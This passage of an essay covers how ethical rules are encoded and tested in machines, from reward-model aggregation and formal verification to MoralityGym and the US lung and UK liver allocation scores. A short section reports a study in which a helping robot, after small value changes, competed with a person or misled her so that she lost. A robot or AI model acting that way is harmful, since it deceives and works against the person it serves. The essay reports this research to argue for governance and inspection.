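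Maximising average value may also leave a minority with very little. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement can fit several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that chooses a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models preferring each answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The system can then offer a user several answers, or pick one of the models at random for each request. Training a separate model for each user would preserve more disagreement, but it could also reinforce the user's existing views.

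### Treating a whole AI system as a voting rule

A reward model or preference model that satisfies every axiom does not guarantee that the finished system will, since later training and the company's own instructions also affect its answers. Bachmann and colleagues therefore apply the axioms to the finished system. They write it as a function

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*,

where *X* is a request, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* people or organisations, and *Y* is the answer. In their example, a chatbot helps school students choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents want information about scholarships, and eight institutions each want prominence for themselves.

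A chatbot that ignores everybody satisfies the anonymity axiom, because it treats everybody equally, but it gives nobody any influence. Bachmann and colleagues find *participation* more useful. This axiom requires that nobody gets a worse answer, by their own standards, because they stated their preferences. A chatbot could fail this requirement if a company used what people reveal to pursue its own aims.

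No language model will satisfy such axioms perfectly, but a tester can count violations. To test participation, the tester would run the system on many requests, remove one party's preferences at a time, and record how often that party prefers the answer produced without its preferences. To test unanimity, the tester could compare the answer based on everyone's preferences with the answer based on no one's. If every party prefers the answer based on no one's, the system has handled their input badly. Over a long series of requests, the tester could also look for parties that lose persistently, such as a university that never appears in the answers although it offers suitable courses.

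These tests need no access to the model's internal workings, so an outside auditor could run them. They require a way to judge which of two answers each party would prefer. This will often be another model trained on comparisons, with the weaknesses already described. Bachmann and colleagues propose the tests but have not yet tried them on a real system.

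## Testing an encoded system

Suppose the relief agency's program picks option A, which leaves 55 people with only one unit each. The agency may have required at least two units for everyone, and a bug may have made the program skip the check. The designer may have written that requirement as an average of two units per person, which A easily meets. Or the agency may have asked for the highest total, in which case the program works correctly and the objection is to the rule. A proof can rule out the bug, and constructed test cases can expose the badly written requirement, but only people can judge whether the rule is acceptable.

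Researchers have often skipped all of these checks. Of the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed in 2020, more than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were evaluated with tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. Nallur compared ten implementations and found user studies for only three. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found no evaluation in nearly half of the papers on top-down designs, perhaps because many of the ideas were never fully built. Most papers on bottom-up designs included an evaluation. There is still no standard measure, so even the evaluated systems are hard to compare.

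### Proving that a program follows its rule

Model checking explores every way a model of the program could run and determines whether a stated property always holds, whereas ordinary testing tries only some cases. For example, if every gain in the supplies table is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are a billion possible tables. A checker could confirm that, for all of them, the agency's program never picks an option below the two-unit floor when another option meets it.

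*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to an uncrewed aircraft that has to choose between plans. The designer ranks ethical concerns by how bad it is to violate them, with harm to people at the top. A planner labels each plan with the concerns it might violate. The aircraft chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious and, if two plans tie, compares their other violations.

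*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier version, which includes an aircraft that is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. Higher numbers mean more serious violations.

| Landing place | Concerns the plan might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to itself (1) |
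| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft chooses the road because the field with people has the most serious violation, and the field with power lines has the same worst violation as the road, plus two others.

The researchers ran the checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any time. They proved that whenever their aircraft chose a plan that violated a concern, every plan it had not tried violated one at least as serious. Each property took less than half a minute to check, because the model had only 54 states. Larger models take much longer. Nallur reports that checking four properties in the 2016 study took four days.

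The 2016 proof shows that the aircraft chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If its camera misses the people in a field, the planner may label the field empty. The aircraft will then land there, and the proof will still be correct. In the earlier version, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. They also assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Proving that the aircraft follows its rule does not justify the rule. The labels ignore probability and scale, so a remote chance of hitting one person counts the same as near certainty of hitting twenty.

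Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a robot's consequence engine, which simulates each action before the robot takes one. Zhong and colleagues report that one property was that the robot selects an action it predicts will end with a person in a hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This again concerns the robot's predictions, not what happens to the person. A proof about the robot's reasoning can also miss errors in its lower-level control, so some teams run physical experiments too.

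This method becomes impractical as the number of cases grows. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a check on a robot that compares two or three possible tasks under Asimov's laws. For each pair of tasks, a law may favour either task or neither. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27 combinations for each law. Ten tasks would form 45 pairs and about 3 × 10²¹ combinations, far too many to try one by one. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) reports experiments on whether checking models built from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions is computationally feasible.

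### Scoring agents that learn

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no written reasoning to check, so researchers usually measure its behaviour. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 small grid worlds based on trolley problems, and ranked lists of norms. An agent has to reach a goal, and the benchmark separately scores how well it follows the norms on the way.

Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The weights differ enough that an improvement of 0.01 on one norm outweighs any change in the norms ranked below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. In one scenario, the agent can let a trolley kill five people, switch it to a track where it kills three, or push one person in front of it. This table shows the overall scores under both rankings of the norms.

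| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | **0.997** | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | **0.796** |

When avoiding personal harm is the top-ranked norm, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly while ignoring every norm except the top-ranked one. Rosen and colleagues also report results for each norm separately, which are more informative.

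They tested several training methods on 14 combinations of norms and scenario types. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never scored above 0.52. The best agent, which was also penalized for breaking norms, scored between 0.79 and 0.996. It beat two methods designed to keep violations below a set limit, the better of which scored between 0.47 and 0.91. These agents had to learn by trial and error, while the software used by Svegliato and colleagues calculated the best policy from a known model. That difference may explain why the experts in Svegliato and colleagues' study did better with a separate rule than with an edited reward.

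In one combination, an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, higher than the 0.849 scored by the better of the two limit-based methods. A benchmark score means little without a random agent's score for comparison. MoralityGym also takes its ranking of norms as given, and Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force.

### Checking that the rule is the one intended

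Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home with the doctrine of double effect and tested it on a simple case in which there is a fire at night and people need the lights on to find their way out. The model assigned a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity. The system ruled out evacuation because having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was a means of getting people out. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

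The program had followed its rule correctly. The description of the case also looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. They therefore reject the view that a system is correct once the people it serves have approved its values. The developers could not at first agree on a remedy. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. As in the footbridge case, the verdict depends on how the modeller represents the causal links.

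The developers found the fault by using a constructed case, a situation in which the designer already knows the right answer. They had tried to verify that the house would always evacuate its occupants in a fire, by day or night. A test by day alone might have missed the fault, since nobody needs the lights then. The aircraft's developers similarly listed four landing places and checked all 15 combinations that might be available. For example, the aircraft should land on a public road only if there is no empty field.

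Good test cases come from thinking about how a rule might go wrong. A dilemma in which ruining one life slightly pleases three people would have exposed the fault in Jeremy's scale. An agency that rescales its theories' scores could add a split that is worse for everyone than an existing one and check whether the winning split changes. It could also rename the sites, which should not affect the result.

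A designer can count how often an aggregation rule violates an axiom, as Bachmann and colleagues propose for chatbots. With three voters and three options, there are 216 possible sets of ballots, and in 12 of them head-to-head majorities form a cycle. If every set is equally likely, a rule that ranks options by those majorities fails to produce a ranking 5.6% of the time. In real votes, the sets are rarely equally likely, and if all three voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the failure rate is zero.

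### How wrong the estimates can be

Even the intended rule can pick the wrong option if its inputs are wrong. A sensitivity test varies an input to find where the decision changes. In the supplies example, the least certain figure might be the gain of nine units for each person at site 1 under option A. If the true gain is *g*, the total for A is 45*g* + 55, and the total for B is 340. A has the higher total only if *g* is more than about 6.3.

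| Method | Choice when *g* is 9 | When the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | A | B wins if *g* is below 6.3 |
| Nash welfare | B | A wins if *g* is above 13.7 |
| Maximin | C | Never |
| Borda count, with people ranking by their own gain | B | Never |

Under total welfare, the decision changes if the true gain is about 30% lower than the estimate, which is the same as the estimate being 42% higher than the true gain. If the estimate were only 30% higher, the true gain would be 6.9 and A would still win.

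The maximin choice does not depend on this figure, because 55 people get one unit under A whatever happens at site 1. But B would win if any one site gained less than two units per person under C, rather than three.

Changing one figure at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If the true gains are all 15% lower than estimated under A and 15% higher under B, the two options tie at 391 units. Errors in A's favour are also more likely than they may seem, because a program that picks the highest estimated total will tend to pick options whose estimates are too high.

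A sensitive decision can still be right. Suppose the agency believes that *g* follows a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 2. B then has a 9% chance of being better, but A still has the higher expected total. Learning the true value of *g* before deciding would raise the expected total by only about four units, so a utilitarian agency should not spend more than that to learn it. This limit would be higher if the estimate were closer to 6.3 or less certain.

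### Judging whether the verdicts are acceptable

The usual test is to compare a program's verdicts with people's. Ethicists may notice distinctions that others miss, and they can say which principle a verdict violates. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that experts are sometimes deeply divided and some philosophers question whether moral expertise exists. The test of GenEth avoided dilemmas likely to divide ethicists, so it did not cover the hardest cases.

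Agreement with the public is easier to measure on a large scale. Delphi, a neural network trained on people's judgments of everyday situations, matched human answers with high accuracy. Members of the public who tried it found inconsistent and offensive answers, and could change a verdict by rewording the question. Zhong and colleagues report that critics also objected to treating moral questions as tests to pass, and to turning a description of what people think into advice about what is right.

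A program's high rate of agreement with people may come mostly from easy cases. A program that agrees with people on 90 obvious cases and guesses yes or no on ten hard ones will agree on about 95 of the 100, so a designer should report the hard cases separately. People's own answers to hard cases also vary from day to day, so the designer should compare how often the program agrees with people to how often people repeat their own earlier answers.

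A program's verdict can match everyone's judgment and still be wrong, because everyone may share the same mistake. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which people in large parts of the world widely accepted until about 150 years ago. A program tested against opinion at that time would have scored well by endorsing slavery. If people's judgments also went into building the program, as with MedEthEx, agreement shows only that the program copied those judgments accurately.

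The people affected can give verdicts and say which outcomes they could not accept. They may also know that a road floods or that a site has no way to store food. Because they have interests at stake, the 45 people at site 1 might approve of A and the other 55 reject it, and a count of approvals would then repeat the vote. The agency could reduce this problem by asking people to review a series of deliveries in which their own site sometimes gains and sometimes loses.

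I think disagreement is more useful than agreement in all these comparisons, because when an ethicist, a resident or survey respondents reject a verdict, the designer can ask why and may find a missing fact or a bad rule. Tolmeijer and colleagues also observe that genuine dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that people mostly agree about mundane cases. A program limited to mundane cases is much easier to judge, and a program that gets them wrong is not ready for harder ones.

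### Explanations, appeals and logs

Only about 35% of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey explained their output, and fewer than 17% let users give feedback. The agency's program could explain its choice by reporting that A's estimated total was 460 units, against 340 for B, and that B would have won if each person at site 1 gained less than 6.3. Someone who knows site 1 would then know to check the estimated gain per person there.

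An appeal needs someone with the authority to change the decision. If a resident disputes a figure, staff can correct it and run the program again. If the resident objects to the rule of maximising the total, the complaint should go to whoever chose that rule, because running the program again will not help. Critics of Delphi worried that automating moral decisions discourages debate, and a program whose users can appeal only against factual errors would deserve the same criticism. For a self-driving car, an appeal comes after the harm, so it can lead to compensation or a better rule but not to a different outcome.

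Appeals also depend on good records. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that write software. An agent adding a feature may also decide how long the feature keeps personal data. If a developer then approves the whole change, nobody may have made that choice deliberately. Cheong and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, pairing written instructions with checks, and recording who approved what. A useful log for the relief agency would contain the inputs, the version of the rule, every option's score and the name of the person who approved the delivery.

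After the delivery, staff can compare the estimates with what people gained. If people at site 1 repeatedly gain six units instead of the estimated nine, the agency should lower its estimates. This corrects the estimates only for the options the agency chooses, because nobody observes what a rejected split would have achieved.

### Changes after release

Rules and inputs change after release, and a proof applies only to the version the researchers checked. The designer should therefore keep the constructed cases and rerun them after every change. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system learning its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alert if the new values conflict with ordinary ethics.

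Some changes are malicious. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a robot that helped a person, played by a second robot, to win a simple game. It predicted where she was going and pointed out the right choice if she was about to make the wrong one. After small changes to how it valued outcomes, the robot used the same ability to predict what would help her to harm her instead. One change made it compete with her for the reward, and another made it mislead her so that she lost, although it gained nothing.

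Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and called for governance backed by legislation. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield later questioned whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

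Someone could also tamper with a car that has no ethical component, so removing the explicit rule would not eliminate the danger. Readable rules may make tampering easier, but they also make it easier to detect, provided an inspector can compare the installed copy with the approved one. Winfield's worry is more serious for a car than for the relief agency, because a car acts before anyone can inspect its decision, while the agency's staff can stop a truck before it leaves.

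## Organ allocation as evidence from real use

Most of the systems described so far have run only in simulations or small studies, but transplant services have used explicit formulas on real patients for years.

Each of these formulas is a short calculation that includes statistical models to predict how long a patient will live. Unlike a general AI agent, it does not perceive a situation or think of options. Hospitals enter the facts, and a surgeon can refuse the organ. The formulas are still evidence about explicit encoding because they turn stated ethical goals into numbers, apply them to thousands of people and produce outcomes that anyone can count. The conditions are also unusually favourable, with one kind of decision, a clear list of candidates and good records. Problems that appear here will probably be worse for a machine with a broader job.

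### How the American lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets transplant policy in the United States, under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Until 2023, it sorted lung patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them by medical score only within each group. A patient just outside the circle ranked below otherwise similar patients inside it, even if the patient outside was sicker. On March 9, 2023, the OPTN replaced the groups with the Composite Allocation Score, which combines points for every factor into one score from 0 to 100.

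The score serves five goals. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, gives the current weights.

| Goal | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---:|
| Medical urgency | Short expected survival in the next year without a transplant | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Long expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (4.72 each) | 14.17 |
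| Patient access | Joining the list before age 18 (18.89), having donated an organ (4.72) | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Short distance from the donor's hospital | 15.00 |

The calculation begins with a prediction. The program takes a baseline curve *S*₀(*t*), the probability that a reference patient is alive on day *t*, and adjusts it for the patient's characteristics *x*, such as age, oxygen needs and how far the patient can walk in six minutes:

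*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)ʳ, where *r* = exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

Adding up *S*(*t*) over every day gives the expected number of days alive. Call this *W* for the next 365 days without a transplant and *P* for the 1,826 days after one. The program then converts each into a rating between 0 and 1:

urgency = (25ᵏ − 1) / 24, where *k* = 1 − *W*/365
survival after transplant = *P*/1826.

Finally, it multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results.

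The urgency curve gives extra priority to people close to death, much as some welfare functions favour the worst-off. A fall in expected survival from 300 days to 200 adds 2.5 points, and a fall from 200 to 100 adds 6.0. Points for expected survival after transplant rise in a straight line, with 4.7 points for each additional year, up to five years. Patients who have donated an organ get the same amount, and those who joined the list before age 18 get as much as four extra years of expected survival would add. These exchange rates are ethical judgments, and anyone can calculate them from the published weights.

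The guide scores several hypothetical patients, including these two:

| | 16-year-old | Points | 69-year-old | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 347 | 0.17 | 200 | 3.23 |
| Expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 1,650 | 21.34 | 1,270 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | O | 4.72 | B | 2.11 |
| Donors ruled out by antibodies | over 99.9% | 4.72 | 51% | 0.45 |
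| Height in cm | 91 | 4.67 | 195 | 0.86 |
| Under 18 when listed | yes | 18.89 | no | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | no | 0 | yes | 4.72 |
| Distance in nautical miles | 120 | 13.14 | 260 | 12.89 |
| **Total** | | **67.64** | | **40.69** |

The older patient is much more likely to die soon, but this is worth only three points. The teenager would rank first even without the points for age, largely because so few donors are suitable. Someone who thinks lungs should go to whoever will die soonest can see which numbers to dispute.

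### Where the weights came from

The OPTN asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare priorities two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other. It also used several rounds of revealed-preference analysis, which, like the kidney surveys, infers weights from choices. According to Valapour and colleagues, those rounds led to candidate biology making up 15% of the score and patient access 20%. The lung committee wanted more evidence about the other three goals, so the researchers simulated how different weights would affect deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant, and transplant programmes.

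The hardest choice was how to weigh urgency against survival after transplant. The previous medical score had given urgency twice the weight of survival, and the committee asked the public whether to keep that ratio or weight the two equally. The OPTN gave each a weight of 25 out of 100, with 25 for patient access, 15 for biology and 10 for efficiency.

People's comparisons therefore influenced the weights but didn't determine them, since patient access ended up with 25% instead of 20%. I think this was sensible, because few people can tell from a percentage who will get a lung, and a simulation at least shows them roughly what they would be choosing.

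### What happened after 2023

The first results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* reports a rise from 281 to 327 transplants per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient waiting for one year. Removals from the list because patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. Survival six months after transplant stayed the same, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

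These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the formula from other changes, such as the growing supply of lungs. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 421 more lung donors in 2024 than in 2023. They also find a record 352 transplants per 100 patient-years among adults in 2024, but deaths before transplant rose that year from 13.4 to 16.2 per 100 patient-years. They suggest the rise in deaths may be temporary, because the sickest patients now leave the list quickly, which changes who remains on it.

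The averages also hide differences between groups. Adults between 150 and 160 cm tall had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024 and a lower transplant rate than people under 150 cm. The height curve gives many points to extremely short people but few to those who are only fairly short. Black candidates had 250 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 366 for white candidates, although race is not an input to the score.

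### A quick correction and a disputed one

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any type can accept type O lungs. The old system gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, and the new score dropped that rule. Transplant rates then fell for type O patients, who make up half the waiting list. The OPTN changed the points on September 27, 2023, less than seven months after the launch.

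The choice of scale determines how many points type O patients get for their blood type. About half of donors are unsuitable for them. The score's curve for height and antibodies is (100ˣ − 1)/99, where *x* is the share of donors ruled out, and it would give type O patients only 9% of the available points. The current blood-type scale is stretched to give them 100%. Even so, type O patients had 271 transplants per 100 patient-years in 2024, compared with 908 for type AB, though death rates were similar across blood types.

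The second correction concerned distance. The share of transplanted lungs that came from a hospital at least 500 miles away rose from 14% in 2019 to 50% in 2024. A formula can make allocation fairer only if staff follow its ranking, but HRSA also found that organisations were increasingly allocating organs out of sequence, to patients who were not next on the list. For lungs, this increase coincided with the new score.

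In November 2025, the OPTN's board voted 30 to 2, as an emergency action, to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink all the others in proportion. According to minutes published by OPTN (2025), out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level, and the whole lung committee was uncomfortable with changing the score at that point. The committee still identified the option it considered most responsible in case the board insisted on a change. Its hurried modelling linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. The chosen option avoided most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, but short patients remained at risk.

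Raising a weight from 10% to 15% sounds moderate. But the board also adopted a steeper distance curve, and the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) show how much that matters. Here are two invented adults who differ only in urgency and distance:

| | Patient J | Patient K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 150 | 300 |
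| Distance in nautical miles | 800 | 100 |
| Old points, urgency + distance | 5.9 + 7.7 = **13.6** | 0.8 + 8.8 = 9.6 |
| New points, urgency + distance | 5.6 + 6.8 = 12.3 | 0.8 + 13.2 = **14.0** |

The change moves K ahead of J, although J is likely to die much sooner. K's advantage for being closer grows from 1.2 points to 6.5. With the old curve and the new weight, it would have been 1.7, so most of the increase comes from the new curve, not the percentage the OPTN announced.

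The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026, and expire after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces them. Public comment came afterwards and closed on July 3. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation objects that the board skipped prior consultation, overrode its own experts and put patients who are hard to match at greater risk.

Plans to extend this kind of score to other organs have stalled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the OPTN to pause the work until it dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. In 2026, HRSA expected wider committee work and policy development to resume only after it awarded a new support contract.

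### The British liver score

The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score has the simpler aim of gaining as many years of life as possible from each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced the score in March 2018 and uses it to allocate most livers from donors who have died of brain injury and whose hearts are still beating. Before then, livers went to regional transplant centres, which chose among their own patients.

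The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict two survival curves, *S*₁ with the transplant and *S*₀ without it. The patient's score is the area between them over five years:

∫₀⁵ (*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)) d*t*.

This is a total-welfare rule that measures welfare in years of life and counts only the first five. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for two years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 62-year-old for 1.5 years without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 28 years and the older one 10.5. But if each can expect to be alive for 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant, the younger patient scores 2.5 and the older one 3.0, so the older patient gets the liver. Most recipients of any age survive five years, so the score depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and younger patients usually survive longer without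 one.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) used records from the Edinburgh transplant unit and found that the score favoured patients older than 60 over younger adults with similarly severe liver disease. It also found that the five-year limit removed the advantage younger people would otherwise get from living longer after a transplant. A lifetime horizon would reverse the bias and might leave older patients with very little chance of a transplant. The choice of horizon is therefore an ethical decision about age, though it looks like a technical setting.

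In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia and colleagues reported that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it, which lowers the cancer patients' apparent need and so their scores. One possible explanation is that the model learned from patients whom doctors had accepted for the list, and doctors accept people with cancer only while their tumours are small. If so, the prediction could be accurate for those patients but wrong about the effect of cancer itself.

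The score has also achieved some of its designers' aims. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that patients survived longer after joining it. Centres also kept control of other livers, mainly from donors whose hearts had stopped, so doctors could give some of those to patients disadvantaged by the score. But this discretion did not correct the formula, which still counted survival only up to five years when the study of age appeared in 2024, six years after the launch.

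### What made revision fast or slow

The blood-type problem was easy to correct. Transplant rates by blood type showed the harm within months, hardly anyone wanted it, and the OPTN had the authority to change the points. The liver score's treatment of younger patients was harder to detect by monitoring, because deaths on the waiting list were falling, as intended. Five-year figures do not show the decades of life that a 30-year-old loses.

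Monitoring by group helps only if it covers the right groups. At a May 2025 meeting, a patient representative asked why the reports did not separately track people waiting for a second lung transplant (OPTN, 2025). Data can also be too poor to use. Valapour and colleagues could not compare patients by antibody level because transplant programmes enter antibodies in a way that maximises the number of donors their patients can be considered for. Monitoring can also stop. *Organ transplant network faces disruption amid shutdown* (Becker's) reports that the federal government told the OPTN's main contractor to pause its monitoring of lung policy during a government shutdown. In June 2026, a month after the new lung weights took effect, the OPTN was still developing dashboards to show out-of-sequence allocation for each organ (OPTN, 2026).

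An American programme that thinks the lung score misjudges a patient can ask a review board for an exception, which changes that patient's points. A programme that objects to the weights themselves has to use public comment or go to the board that sets them. Shortly before the July deadline, nearly 350 people had commented through the Lung Transplant Foundation's platform. Public comment is much less useful when it opens after the change has taken effect, although the twelve-month limit means the board must at least make another decision.

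A body that can revise a formula quickly can also make it worse quickly. In the blood-type case, the OPTN had measured a harm before it acted, but in the distance case, the board relied on limited modelling while the problem it wanted to solve was already shrinking.

### Does one score hide the value choices?

Critics of such scores say that a single number makes ethical compromises look like measurements. The precise-looking weight of 23.6111, for example, is only 25 reduced to make room for a larger distance weight. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Florida, argue that older patients with scarred lungs are disadvantaged in two ways. They get fewer points because they are likely to survive for less time after a transplant, and the new weights make it harder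 for them to get lungs from far away. Neither rule mentions older patients with this disease, so readers of the weights could easily miss the combined effect.

Defenders reply that a score reveals choices that used to be harder to find. When a British transplant centre picked a patient from its own list, outsiders had no number to dispute. AOPO also welcomed the lung score because the OPTN could adjust the weights as conditions changed.

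Because the formula is public, people can also check critics' claims. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, proposed taking the extra distance points only from children, by cutting their priority from 20 points to 15. Sinha's argument that no adult, however ill, could overcome even 15 points is incorrect. With urgency weighted at 25, an adult expected to live 50 days gets 15.7 points for urgency alone, enough to overtake an otherwise identical child who is in no immediate danger.

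I find the defenders more persuasive, provided the public body also publishes how the formula affects particular kinds of patient. Few people waiting for a lung will calculate an exponential curve, but most could understand a table showing that J used to come before K and now comes after K.
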